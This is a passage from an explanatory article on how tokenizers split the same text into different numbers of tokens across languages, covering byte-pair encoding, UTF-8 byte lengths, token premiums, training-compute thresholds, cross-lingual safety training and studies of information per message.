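# How tokenization differs between languages, and what that means for compute thresholds, safety training and cost

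## Tokens, bytes, training compute and safety training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in and produce text as tokens. A token is often a word or a piece of one. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, and the developer finalizes it before training the model. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. This matters because companies charge for their models by the token, and some laws regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, which depends on the number of tokens.

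*Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the model, shows the effect with a short greeting in 20 languages. The English version begins "Hello, my name is GPT-4o" and ends "it's nice to meet you!" The Hindi begins "नमस्ते, मेरा नाम जीपीटी-4o है" and ends "आपसे मिलकर अच्छा लगा!" The token counts below are OpenAI's, and the other two rows come from counting the characters and bytes of the full text.

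| | English | Hindi | Hindi ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 82 | 87 | 1.06 |
| Bytes | 82 | 219 | 2.67 |
| Tokens, previous tokenizer | 27 | 90 | 3.33 |
| Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 24 | 31 | 1.29 |

The Hindi greeting has only five more characters than the English one, counting each vowel sign as a character. But it takes up well over twice as many bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. The ratio of Hindi to English tokens depends heavily on the tokenizer. It fell from 3.33 to 1.29 for the same Hindi text when OpenAI replaced one tokenizer with another.

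### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems. This version starts from single letters, counts every pair of neighbouring units in a training text, and joins the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever that pair occurs. It repeats the counting and joining until it reaches the number of merges the developer has chosen.

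The toy corpus from Sennrich and colleagues has four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At the start, the pairs e+s and s+t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". BPE breaks the tie by merging the pair that appeared first, e+s. The table leaves out the end-of-word marker that Sennrich and colleagues add.

| Merge | Pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
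|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | low, low·e·r, ne·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | low, low·e·r, new·est, w·i·d·est |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | low, low·e·r, newest, w·i·d·est |

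The tokenizer splits new text into letters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lowest" is not in the corpus, but these seven merges turn it into two tokens, low·est.

If we add the Russian word новый ("new") to the corpus once, each pair of letters in it has a count of one. The English words need five more merges to become single tokens, and those merges have counts of two or three, so they all come before any merge in the Russian word. A developer who stops at twelve merges gets one token for each of the four English words and five tokens, one per letter, for the Russian word.

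Real vocabularies are much bigger. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, list 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-4o. But pairs compete for places in the same way, and the competition leaves traces in the finished tokenizer. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used those traces to estimate what text a tokenizer had learned from. Write αᵢ for the share of language i in the training text, and cᵢ(p) for how often the pair p occurs in that language after the merges made so far. If BPE merged the pair m next, then m must have been the most frequent pair overall:

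Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p), for every other pair p.

Each merge adds many inequalities of this kind, which together narrow down the shares. By this method, the estimate for the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, is that about 99% of its training text was English. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the estimate is 39% non-English.

The inequality also explains why English ends up with the long tokens. Suppose that English makes up 99% of the text and Hindi the other 1%. The tokenizer then merges a Hindi pair before an English one only if the Hindi pair is at least 99 times as common within Hindi as the English pair is within English. Increasing a language's share of the training text can lower its token count considerably. When Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, gave French a quarter of a tokenizer's training text, the French token count fell from about 1.8 times the English one to 1.17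 times. Other factors matter too. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained separate tokenizers for 97 languages on equal amounts of text, and the token counts for the same content still differed widely.

### How letters become bytes

Most tokenizers now start BPE one level below letters, from bytes, which lets them represent any character at all. The bytes come from UTF-8, the encoding that nearly every web page uses. Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, gives each character a number, and UTF-8 turns that number into one to four bytes. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out the ranges:

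| Character number (hexadecimal) | Bytes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 to 007F | 1 | unaccented Latin letters, digits, spaces, common punctuation |
| 0080 to 07FF | 2 | Cyrillic, Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, many accented Latin letters |
| 0800 to FFFF | 3 | Devanagari (the script of Hindi), most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters |
| 10000 to 10FFFF | 4 | emoji, rarer Chinese characters |

In UTF-8, a character takes about one byte in English, two in Russian or Arabic and three in Hindi or Chinese. In a sequence of several bytes, the first byte uses some of its bits to indicate the length of the sequence, and each later byte has six bits free for the character number. A two-byte sequence has 11 bits for that number, enough for values up to 07FF in hexadecimal. Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, starts at 0900, so its letters take three bytes. This length depends only on the character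 number and is unrelated to how much a letter conveys.

For a tokenizer that starts from bytes, "new" is three units and новый is ten. BPE has to use merges to reassemble the Russian letters before it can build syllables or words. If the training text contained too little of a language, some letters stay split. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the four-letter Bulgarian word защо ("why"), which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into six tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer uses one token for the English word "you" but nine for one of the words for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar. Hindi did somewhat better with that tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues found that it averaged about one Devanagari character per token, consistent with the 90 tokens needed for the 87-character greeting.

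### Token premium, byte premium and compression rate

The *token premium* of a language is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number the same content needs in English, using the same tokenizer. The *byte premium* is the same ratio in bytes. The *compression rate* of a tokenizer on a language is the average number of bytes of text per token. Terminology varies between papers. For example, "parity" means a ratio of bytes in some papers and a ratio of tokens in others.

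*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) points out that the byte premium depends on both how many bytes the characters take and how many characters the language uses for the same content. For the Hindi greeting, the first factor is 2.52 (spaces and punctuation still take one byte) and the second is 1.06, which multiply to a byte premium of 2.67. The two factors can also offset each other. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but Chinese text uses so few of them that Petrov and colleagues measured a byte premium of 0.93, slightly below English.

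The byte premium belongs to the language and its encoding, whatever the tokenizer. To get from there to tokens, divide the bytes of each text by its compression rate:

tokens in language L = bytes in L ÷ bytes per token in L

tokens in English = bytes in English ÷ bytes per token in English

Dividing the first line by the second gives

**token premium = byte premium × (English bytes per token ÷ L's bytes per token).**

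For Hindi, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, measured a byte premium of 2.6 on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences that professional translators put into some 200 languages. (A different collection gave Arnett, Chang and Bergen 2.37, so the second digit deserves little trust.) A common BPE tokenizer averages about 4.5 bytes per token on English. If it also reached 4.5 bytes per token on Hindi, the token premium would be

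2.6 × (4.5 ÷ 4.5) = 2.6.

If English and Hindi tokens both average 4.5 bytes, Hindi therefore still needs 2.6 times as many tokens for the same text, which is its full byte premium. For Hindi to need no more tokens than English, a Hindi token would have to hold 2.6 × 4.5 = 11.7 bytes instead. That would lengthen it from one and a half Devanagari letters to just under four, which is still slightly shorter than the four or five letters in an English token.

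The formula can also be used to calculate relative bytes per token from the token and byte premiums. Arimbur and colleagues measured Hindi token premiums of 4.78 for GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 for GPT-4o's, which OpenAI's GPT-5 family also uses. With a byte premium of 2.6, the older tokenizer put about half as many bytes into a Hindi token as into an English one. The newer tokenizer puts about two thirds more bytes into a Hindi token than into an English one, but Hindi still needs 57% more tokens than English. Anyone who looked only at bytes per token would conclude that GPT-4o's tokenizer favours Hindi, which is why Arnett and colleagues reject that measure for comparing languages.

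A token premium divides a language's token count by the same tokenizer's English count, so a tokenizer that uses many tokens for English looks fairer than it is. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports about 4.2 to 4.8 English characters per token for most tokenizers, but 3.1 for the tokenizer used by Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and 4.8. This partly explains why the Claude models' premiums look low, and the models need more tokens for a given text than those premiums suggest.

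*Bits per byte*, the usual score for how well a model predicts text, can mislead in a similar way. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger its error in bits. The score is the total error over a text divided by the text's length in bytes. It allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, because the tokenizer doesn't change the number of bytes, but not between languages, because the same content can take more bytes in one language than in another. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for each language with equal compute and got 0.960 bits per byte for English and 0.337 for Hindi, where lower is better. They also trained on English text with a dummy byte inserted between each byte and the next. The score dropped to 0.492, though the text contained the same information.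 Most of Hindi's apparent advantage comes from this kind of padding.

### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. A simple rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are in large tables called matrices. To process one token, the model multiplies each matrix entry by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. This process, called the forward pass, therefore takes two operations per parameter per token.

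Training then calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the prediction error. This "backward" pass goes through the layers in reverse and does two calculations for every matrix. One finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which is used to calculate the corrections to the preceding layer. The other finds how the error depends on the matrix's entries, which is used to update them. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, and the forward pass brings the total to six.

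The rule leaves out some work, mainly the step called attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another and whose cost grows faster than the length of the text. Limisiewicz and colleagues computed the exact number of operations for their experiments, but they use the rule for their theory and write it in terms of bytes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × (bytes of text ÷ bytes per token).

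A trillion bytes of English, at 4.5 bytes per token, is about 222 billion tokens, and training a 10-billion-parameter model on it once takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A Hindi translation of the same text, also at 4.5 bytes per token, is 578 billion tokens and takes 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. The ratio is again 2.6. For a model of fixed size, the token premium is also the ratio of the compute needed to train on the same content.

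A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting to a regulator. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But two developers who train equally large models on the same texts in different languages can use quite different amounts of compute, because tokenizers split some languages into more tokens than others.

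### Pretraining and safety training

Most of the text is used in pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of writing and the training procedure corrects its parameters. The model learns languages and general knowledge at this stage. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, including instructions for a crime. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on scores for its own answers. Safety training is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or handle them with care. OpenAI, for instance, attributes GPT-4o's safety partly to filtering the training data and partly to refining the model's behaviour after pretraining.

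Developers do most of their safety training in English, though they seldom publish the exact mix. For other languages they rely largely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another. It is not obvious that this should work, because a request in Hindi shares almost no tokens with its English translation, and an older tokenizer splits the Hindi into a long string of single characters. A refusal learned in English carries over only as far as pretraining has taught the model to treat the two requests alike.

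The first question is whether the extra tokens are pure overhead. If a Hindi text needs 2.6 times as many tokens as its English original, each token may carry proportionally less information, or the model may benefit from the additional computation. The answer affects how equally a FLOP threshold treats developers working in different languages. Two separate questions are whether safety training in English protects people who write in other languages, and whether the tokenizer contributes to any failures. The last question is how much more a Hindi speaker pays than an English speaker for the same answer.

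## Token counts for the same text in different languages

A language's token premium is the number of tokens in a text in that language divided by the number in the English version. Measuring it doesn't require running a language model, only a laptop, a tokenizer and a parallel text, meaning the same text in several languages. The parallel text keeps the content fixed, whereas comparing Hindi newspapers with American ones would mix the effect of language with the effect of subject matter. A tokenizer always splits the same string in the same way, so the counts are exact and the uncertainty in the premium comes from the choice of text.

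### The 2023 comparison

Petrov and colleagues believed they were the first to compare languages in this way on a parallel text. Their main comparison covers 17 tokenizers and uses the roughly 2,000 sentences of FLORES-200. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premiums ranged from 1.48 for Portuguese to 15.05 for Shan. Five tokenizers from models designed to be multilingual generally had lower premiums, but each had at least one language with a premium above 2.5.

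They also tested tokenizers built for a single language other than English. With a French tokenizer, English needed 20% more tokens than French, but Catalan needed 59% more and Haitian Creole, whose vocabulary is largely French, needed 58% more. With a German tokenizer, English needed 35% more tokens than standard German, and the dialect of Bern needed 59% more. So a close relative of the tokenizer's target language can need more tokens than English does.

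Replacing the learned vocabulary with bytes or characters shrinks the gaps between languages but leaves large ones. In bytes, the same content ranges from 0.87 times the English length in Yue Chinese (Cantonese) to 3.94 times in Shan, a 4.5-fold difference. In characters, it ranges from 0.31 times in Yue Chinese to 1.42 times in Shan, a 4.6-fold difference. Shan text is long by both measures because its vowel signs and other marks are separate characters, and each takes three bytes.

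### The 2026 recounts

Developers have since replaced most of those tokenizers. Serval repeated the exercise in September 2026 on NTREX-128, a collection of 1,997 sentences from English news stories with professional translations. The count covers 124 non-English translations, which is somewhat fewer than 124 languages, since French and Canadian French count separately and Serbian appears in two scripts. The median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as the English, depending on which of six openly available tokenizers did the splitting. Here are some of the premiums:

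| | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Gemma 3 (Google) | Tekken (Mistral) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Llama 3 (Meta) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 4.56 | 2.63 | 2.90 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
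| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 6.27 | 8.50 | 6.46 |

The choice of tokenizer affects the premium far more for some languages than for others. The premiums for Wolof and Tahitian, which use the Latin alphabet, hardly change between tokenizers. The premium for Khmer, which has its own script, varies almost sixfold. No tokenizer in the table is best for every language. Tekken has the lowest premiums for French and Arabic but the highest for Chinese and Khmer.

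A large supply of text doesn't guarantee a low premium either. French is one of the best-documented languages, but its translation ranked only between 9th and 24th of 124 for fewest tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Chinese needed fewer tokens than French with every tokenizer in the table except Tekken.

The same held for Claude's tokenizer, with premiums of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. Anthropic doesn't publish that tokenizer, so Serval sent the sentences one at a time to Anthropic's token-counting service and subtracted the seven tokens it adds to each message. Anthropic calls the service's counts estimates, so these two figures are a little less certain than the others.

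Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, went back to FLORES-200 and its 200 languages with ten tokenizers released between 2018 and 2024. Three of the ten are successive OpenAI tokenizers, which gives a rough history:

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | 4.60 | 2.47 | 1.50 |
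| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Most of the improvement for Hindi, Armenian and Telugu came in the last step. Armenian did not improve in the step before it. Shan also improved, but it still needs eight times as many tokens as English for the same text.

### The effect of script

Churchill and Skiena plotted the average premium against the number of speakers, and the smaller languages split into two groups. Those in Latin script had fairly low premiums, and those in other scripts had high ones. This comparison can't separate the effect of script from other differences between languages such as Danish and Shan, but comparing the same language in two scripts can.

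Tamasheq, a Berber language of the Sahara, is one. FLORES-200 has it in the Latin alphabet and in its traditional script, Tifinagh, and of all the languages plotted by Churchill and Skiena it gained the most from the change to Latin letters. The detailed tables in Petrov and colleagues give the figures, all relative to English:

| Tamasheq | Latin script | Tifinagh | Tifinagh ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
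| Characters | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Bytes | 1.01 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| Tokens, GPT-4 | 2.22 | 10.13 | 4.56 |

The two versions have almost the same number of characters, but the Tifinagh version needs 4.56 times as many tokens. It takes up 2.27 times as many bytes, because UTF-8 uses three bytes for a Tifinagh letter and one for a plain Latin letter. The tokenizer also fits only half as many bytes into a Tifinagh token as into a Latin one, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2.0 (4.56 ÷ 2.27).

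Writing South Asian languages in Latin letters saves tokens only with some tokenizers, mostly older ones. Arimbur and colleagues compared token counts for about 10,000 Wikipedia strings in each of 12 South Asian languages, in the native script and in Latin spellings written by native speakers. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin spelling needed between 25% and 53% as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two counts were within 10% of each other for most of the languages. With the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, a model that the Indian company Sarvam AI built for Indian languages, the Latin spelling needed 55% to 86% more tokens for the nine languages whose native scripts belong to the same family as Devanagari.

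### Splitting the French premium

French shares its alphabet with English, apart from a few accents, so its premium can't have much to do with bytes. Part of it comes from the length of the text. The premium is the product of two ratios:

premium = (characters in L ÷ characters in English) × (tokens per character in L ÷ tokens per character in English).

The French translations that Serval used have 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.15 times as many tokens per character on the French, so

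1.18 × 1.15 = 1.36.

The French text is 18% longer than the English, so it would need 18% more tokens even if a tokenizer's French and English tokens were equally long on average. This difference is the same for every tokenizer. English tokens are also longer on average than French ones, by a factor that ranges from 1.11 for Tekken to 1.33 for Llama 3.

The same split works for other languages if we combine the character counts of Petrov and colleagues with Churchill and Skiena's premiums for GPT-4o, both from FLORES-200:

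| | Characters ÷ English | Tokens per character ÷ English | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| French (news text) | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.34 | 3.7 | 1.26 |
| Amharic | 0.67 | 8.8 | 5.91 |

French and Chinese have similar token premiums for opposite reasons. The French text is longer than the English and uses only slightly more tokens per character. The Chinese text has a third as many characters, but each uses 3.7 times as many tokens as an English character. An Amharic character stands for a whole syllable, so the text is a third shorter than the English, but its premium is still almost six.

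Serval describes this split as accounting rather than an explanation, which seems right. A tokenizer can compensate for longer text with longer tokens, so the 18% isn't a minimum. The 1.18 ratio comes from particular translators' versions of particular news stories and isn't a constant of French, although Petrov and colleagues found almost the same ratio, 1.19, on FLORES-200.

### What the ratio leaves out

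A high English count can make a tokenizer's premium for other languages look much smaller, because the premium is measured relative to English. Serval's English news text takes between 52,000 and 54,000 tokens with the six open tokenizers and about 84,000 with Claude's. The French version takes about 122,000 tokens with Claude's tokenizer and 71,000 with Tekken.

Compare Claude's tokenizer with Llama 3's. Claude's has the lower French premium, 1.45 against 1.58. But 1.58 times 54,000 is only about 85,000, so Claude's tokenizer needs over 40% more tokens than Llama 3's for the same French text. A French speaker who chose by premium would choose the tokenizer that produces more tokens. (Whether that costs more money depends on the price of a token, which also differs between companies.)

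One remedy is to divide every count by the same English count, as Arimbur and colleagues did using the English count from GPT-4o's tokenizer. By the ordinary premium, Sarvam-1 does better on Hindi than the same company's later Sarvam-30B, at 1.14 against 1.31. But Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English, and with the common denominator both Sarvam models score 1.33. In a comparison of two other languages under one tokenizer, the English count cancels out. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, French needs 1.36 ÷ 1.26 = 1.08 times as many tokens as Chinese.

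### How far to trust the counts

Serval gives a 95% interval for each French and Chinese premium, extending at most 0.023 on either side. The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recomputes the premium 2,000 times, each time on 123 documents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the 123 in the collection. The spread of the results shows how much the premium would change with other news stories of the same kind, but not with a different kind of text.

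Serval's data allow a check on this because they include a second parallel collection, of 1,000 sentences. The French premium was lower on that collection for all seven tokenizers, by 0.03 to 0.09, and every difference was larger than the interval allows for. But the tokenizers ranked in the same order on both collections. Comparisons between tokenizers on one text therefore seem more reliable than the premiums themselves, perhaps because a wordy translation raises all the counts together.

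Token counts also depend on the translator. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights across 31 languages. Two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations gave premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer, so a difference of a few hundredths between two languages could come from the translations alone.

Most of Câmara's figures for GPT-4o's tokenizer are close to everyone else's. For Hindi, for example, Câmara reports 1.53, compared with 1.57 in Arimbur and colleagues, 1.59 in Churchill and Skiena, and 1.61 in Serval. But for Vietnamese, Câmara reports 3.56, while Churchill and Skiena report 1.50. Legal language can hardly explain a gap that large. I can only guess that the accents are the cause.

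Unicode can represent a Vietnamese letter such as ế either as one character or as an e followed by two separate accents, and the second form produces many more tokens. Serval converted all texts to the single-character form before counting, but Câmara doesn't mention doing so. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer gave 1.47 on the same Vietnamese text, which would be consistent with it recombining the accents before splitting the text.

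Some published figures compare tokens per word, which differs from the premium used here. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) divides tokens per word in each of 19 African languages by tokens per word in English, and treats the result as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning. This is accurate only if both versions have the same number of words. For Amharic with GPT-4's tokenizer, the per-word ratio is 9.68, which overstates the premium of 7.68 that Petrov and colleagues found by counting tokens in whole texts. The gap implies that the Amharic version has about 79% as many words as the English. For Yoruba, the per-word ratio of 2.55 understates the whole-text premium of 2.96.

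Somide tested whether the kind of text matters. Across 12 languages, the ratios from FLORES-200 and from a collection of news had a correlation of 0.998. This suggests that the general pattern holds, but single languages can still shift. Yoruba's ratio, for example, rose from 1.85 to 2.05 with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A second check found a correlation of 0.9998, but it adds very little because it used a collection built from FLORES-200.

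Very low premiums may be misleading, because some tokenizers lower the count by discarding text they don't recognize. Churchill and Skiena report a premium of 0.29 for Chinese with the tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2019. That tokenizer probably replaces whole stretches of Chinese with a single "unknown" token. This is much more likely than the explanation Churchill and Skiena suggest, that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, and their own breakdown of the vocabulary lists only ten characters of that length. Their figure of 0.49 for Shan with a multilingual version of BERT, another Google model, probably has the same cause. Petrov and colleagues left out any language in which a tokenizer failed to recognize more than 10% of the characters, and Câmara also removed such cases. Tokenizers that start from bytes don't have this problem.

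Nearly all of these texts are also translations, mostly from English. Petrov and colleagues note that FLORES-200 is full of English names and institutions, which may favour English. According to its documentation, translators worked on some languages from a Spanish, French, Russian or Arabic version, but it doesn't list which languages. One dataset used by Arimbur and colleagues was instead translated into English. It contains 13,732 social media posts written in Hinglish, a mix of English and Hindi in Latin letters. The Hinglish originals needed 1.28 times as many tokens as their English translations with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.36 times as many with GPT-4's. For formal Hindi in Devanagari, the GPT-4 figure is much higher, at 4.78. A premium measured on translated encyclopedia or news text can therefore be a poor guide to the premium for what people type into a chatbot.

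Several of the people who made these counts have an interest in the results. Serval built a competing tokenizer for French and presents it in the same paper, Arimbur and colleagues offer one for Indian languages, and Câmara founded a company that develops language models. They therefore have a reason to stress the size of the problem, but the counts would be hard to distort unnoticed, since anyone can repeat them by downloading the open tokenizers and texts. The close agreement on Hindi also suggests that the counts are sound.

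### Why a premium needs a tokenizer's name

*Removable and Irreducible* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) found that the same Telugu sentences need 8.29 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.93 times as many with GPT-4o's. It concludes that the premium comes from the tokenizer, not the language. This slightly overstates the case, because a language's spelling and the number of characters it needs also affect the token count. Mizo, a language of north-eastern India that uses the Latin alphabet, needed between 1.78 and 2.06 times as many tokens as English on all the tokenizers that Arimbur and colleagues tried.

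The premium depends on both the language and the tokenizer, and newer tokenizers don't lower it for every language. For Santali, which has its own script, the premium rose from 12.76 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 13.72 with GPT-4o's. With Sarvam-30B's tokenizer, Santali needs only 1.81 times as many tokens as English.

Hindi and Urdu are the clearest example. They are nearly the same language in everyday speech, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. Hindi's premium is 1.57 and Urdu's is 1.66 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 1.14 and 7.41 with Sarvam-1's.

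## Whether languages differ in the information they carry

An Urdu text can hardly contain six times as much information as its Hindi version, so each of Sarvam-1's Urdu tokens must carry much less information than each of its Hindi tokens. For languages as different as English and Hindi, the same conclusion needs an argument that a message holds about the same amount of information in every language.

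Information per message is easy to confuse with information per symbol. A Chinese character carries more information than an English letter, but English uses more letters to convey the same message. Information per token is the information in the message divided by the number of tokens, so it changes with the tokenizer even when the text stays the same.

### Surprisal

Information theory measures information by how unexpected something is. The *surprisal* of a symbol, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. A symbol with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one that is certain to occur has 0 bits. The surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its symbols.

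Suppose that a model has read "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 1/8. Here is what happens if the tokenizer splits the word:

| Split | Probability of each token | Surprisal of each token (bits) | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| m·at | 1/4, 1/2 | 2, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| m·a·t | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |

The probabilities in each row multiply to 1/8, so the total is always 3 bits. Splitting the word only spreads those bits over more tokens. (With real models the total shifts a little, because a model trained on different tokens learns slightly different probabilities.)

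Some tokens carry almost no information, like the "t" in the last row. In UTF-8, every Devanagari letter starts with the same byte, and its second byte has only two possible values. If a tokenizer splits Hindi letters into bytes, a model in the middle of a Hindi text can predict the first byte of the next letter almost perfectly.

A high surprisal can mean that the text carries a lot of information or that the model is bad at predicting it. A model's average surprisal can't be lower than the true unpredictability of the language, called its *entropy*, so a measured surprisal is an upper limit on the information in the text. How far it exceeds the true value depends on the model.

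### Speech in 17 languages

The best-known evidence that languages convey information equally well comes from speech. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading versions of the same 15 short texts aloud in 17 European and Asian languages. They calculated speech rate by dividing the number of syllables by the reading time, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. They counted the syllables in each word's dictionary pronunciation, so "probably" had three even if the speaker dropped one.

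They estimated the information per syllable separately, from large collections of written text. For each language, they calculated how unpredictable a syllable is, on average, given the previous syllable of the same word. The results ranged from 4.8 bits in Basque to 8.0 in Vietnamese. Eight bits is equivalent to a choice among 256 equally likely syllables, and five bits to a choice among 32.

Multiplying the two gives bits per second:

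information rate = bits per syllable × syllables per second.

Speakers of languages with less information per syllable tended to talk faster (the correlation was −0.71). The information rate averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5. To convey 39 bits per second, a speaker needs about eight syllables per second in Basque but about five in Vietnamese.

Information rates are similar across languages but not equal. In Coupé and colleagues' statistical model, the standard deviation between languages was 13% of the mean for speech rate and 8% for information rate, so the trade-off removes only some of the difference between languages.

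The number 39 also depends on the method. A listener can use the whole conversation to guess the next syllable, but this calculation uses only the syllable before it, and nothing at the start of a word. More context would lower the figure, probably most for languages with short words, such as Vietnamese, where the calculation has the least context.

One of the study's checks is relevant to tokens, though how fast people talk is not. Coupé and colleagues compared the number of syllables that each language needed for the 15 texts. Languages with more bits per syllable needed fewer syllables, and the correlation between bits per syllable and this measure of compactness was 0.91. We would expect this if a message carried roughly the same information in each language.

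Written language shows a similar trade-off across many more languages. Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, trained a language model on texts in 2,069 languages. Languages that were harder to predict in one collection of texts tended to be harder in the others, which they took as evidence that languages are not equally complex. But their follow-up with another colleague, *Human languages trade off complexity against efficiency* (2025), found that languages with more information per symbol use fewer symbols for a message. Languages can therefore differ consistently in information per symbol and still carry similar amounts of information per message.

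### Predicting the same text in different languages

A more direct approach is to train the same kind of model on the same content in many languages and add up the surprisal of the whole text. Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues did this in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018), using European Parliament speeches in 21 languages. Their main model was a small neural network that predicted one character at a time, so it needed no tokenizer.

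They divided the total surprisal in each language by the number of characters in the English version. Dividing by each language's own characters would have lowered the scores of languages with longer spellings. For example, Czech *puč* and German *Putsch* are the same word, so a model that gave both the same probability would score half as many bits per character on the German one. Because every language has the same denominator, the ratio between two languages' scores is the ratio of their total surprisals.

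Cotterell and colleagues suspected that inflection, the changes in word endings for things like tense and case, makes a language harder to predict. They counted the distinctions that each language's inflection makes, and also repeated the experiment after replacing every word with its dictionary form. Some of the results:

| | Inflectional distinctions | Bits per English character | Same, dictionary forms only |
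|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| French | 30 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Hungarian | 94 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Lithuanian | 152 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

English had the lowest surprisal and Hungarian had the highest, 28% above English. Across the 21 languages, those with more inflection tended to have higher surprisal (a rank correlation of 0.59), but this correlation disappeared when dictionary forms replaced the inflected words. With that change, Finnish went from much harder to predict than English to slightly easier.

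This shows that the extra bits come from the word endings, but not why. The endings might carry information that the English version leaves out, or they might be predictable from the rest of the sentence, in which case a better model would need fewer bits for them. Cotterell and colleagues left the question open.

A year later, largely the same team cast doubt on the link itself. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, trained better models and added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, for a total of 69 languages. They assumed that the surprisal of a sentence is a product:

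surprisal = amount of content × difficulty of the language × random variation.

The amount of content is the same for all translations of a sentence, so comparing the translations gives an estimate of each language's difficulty.

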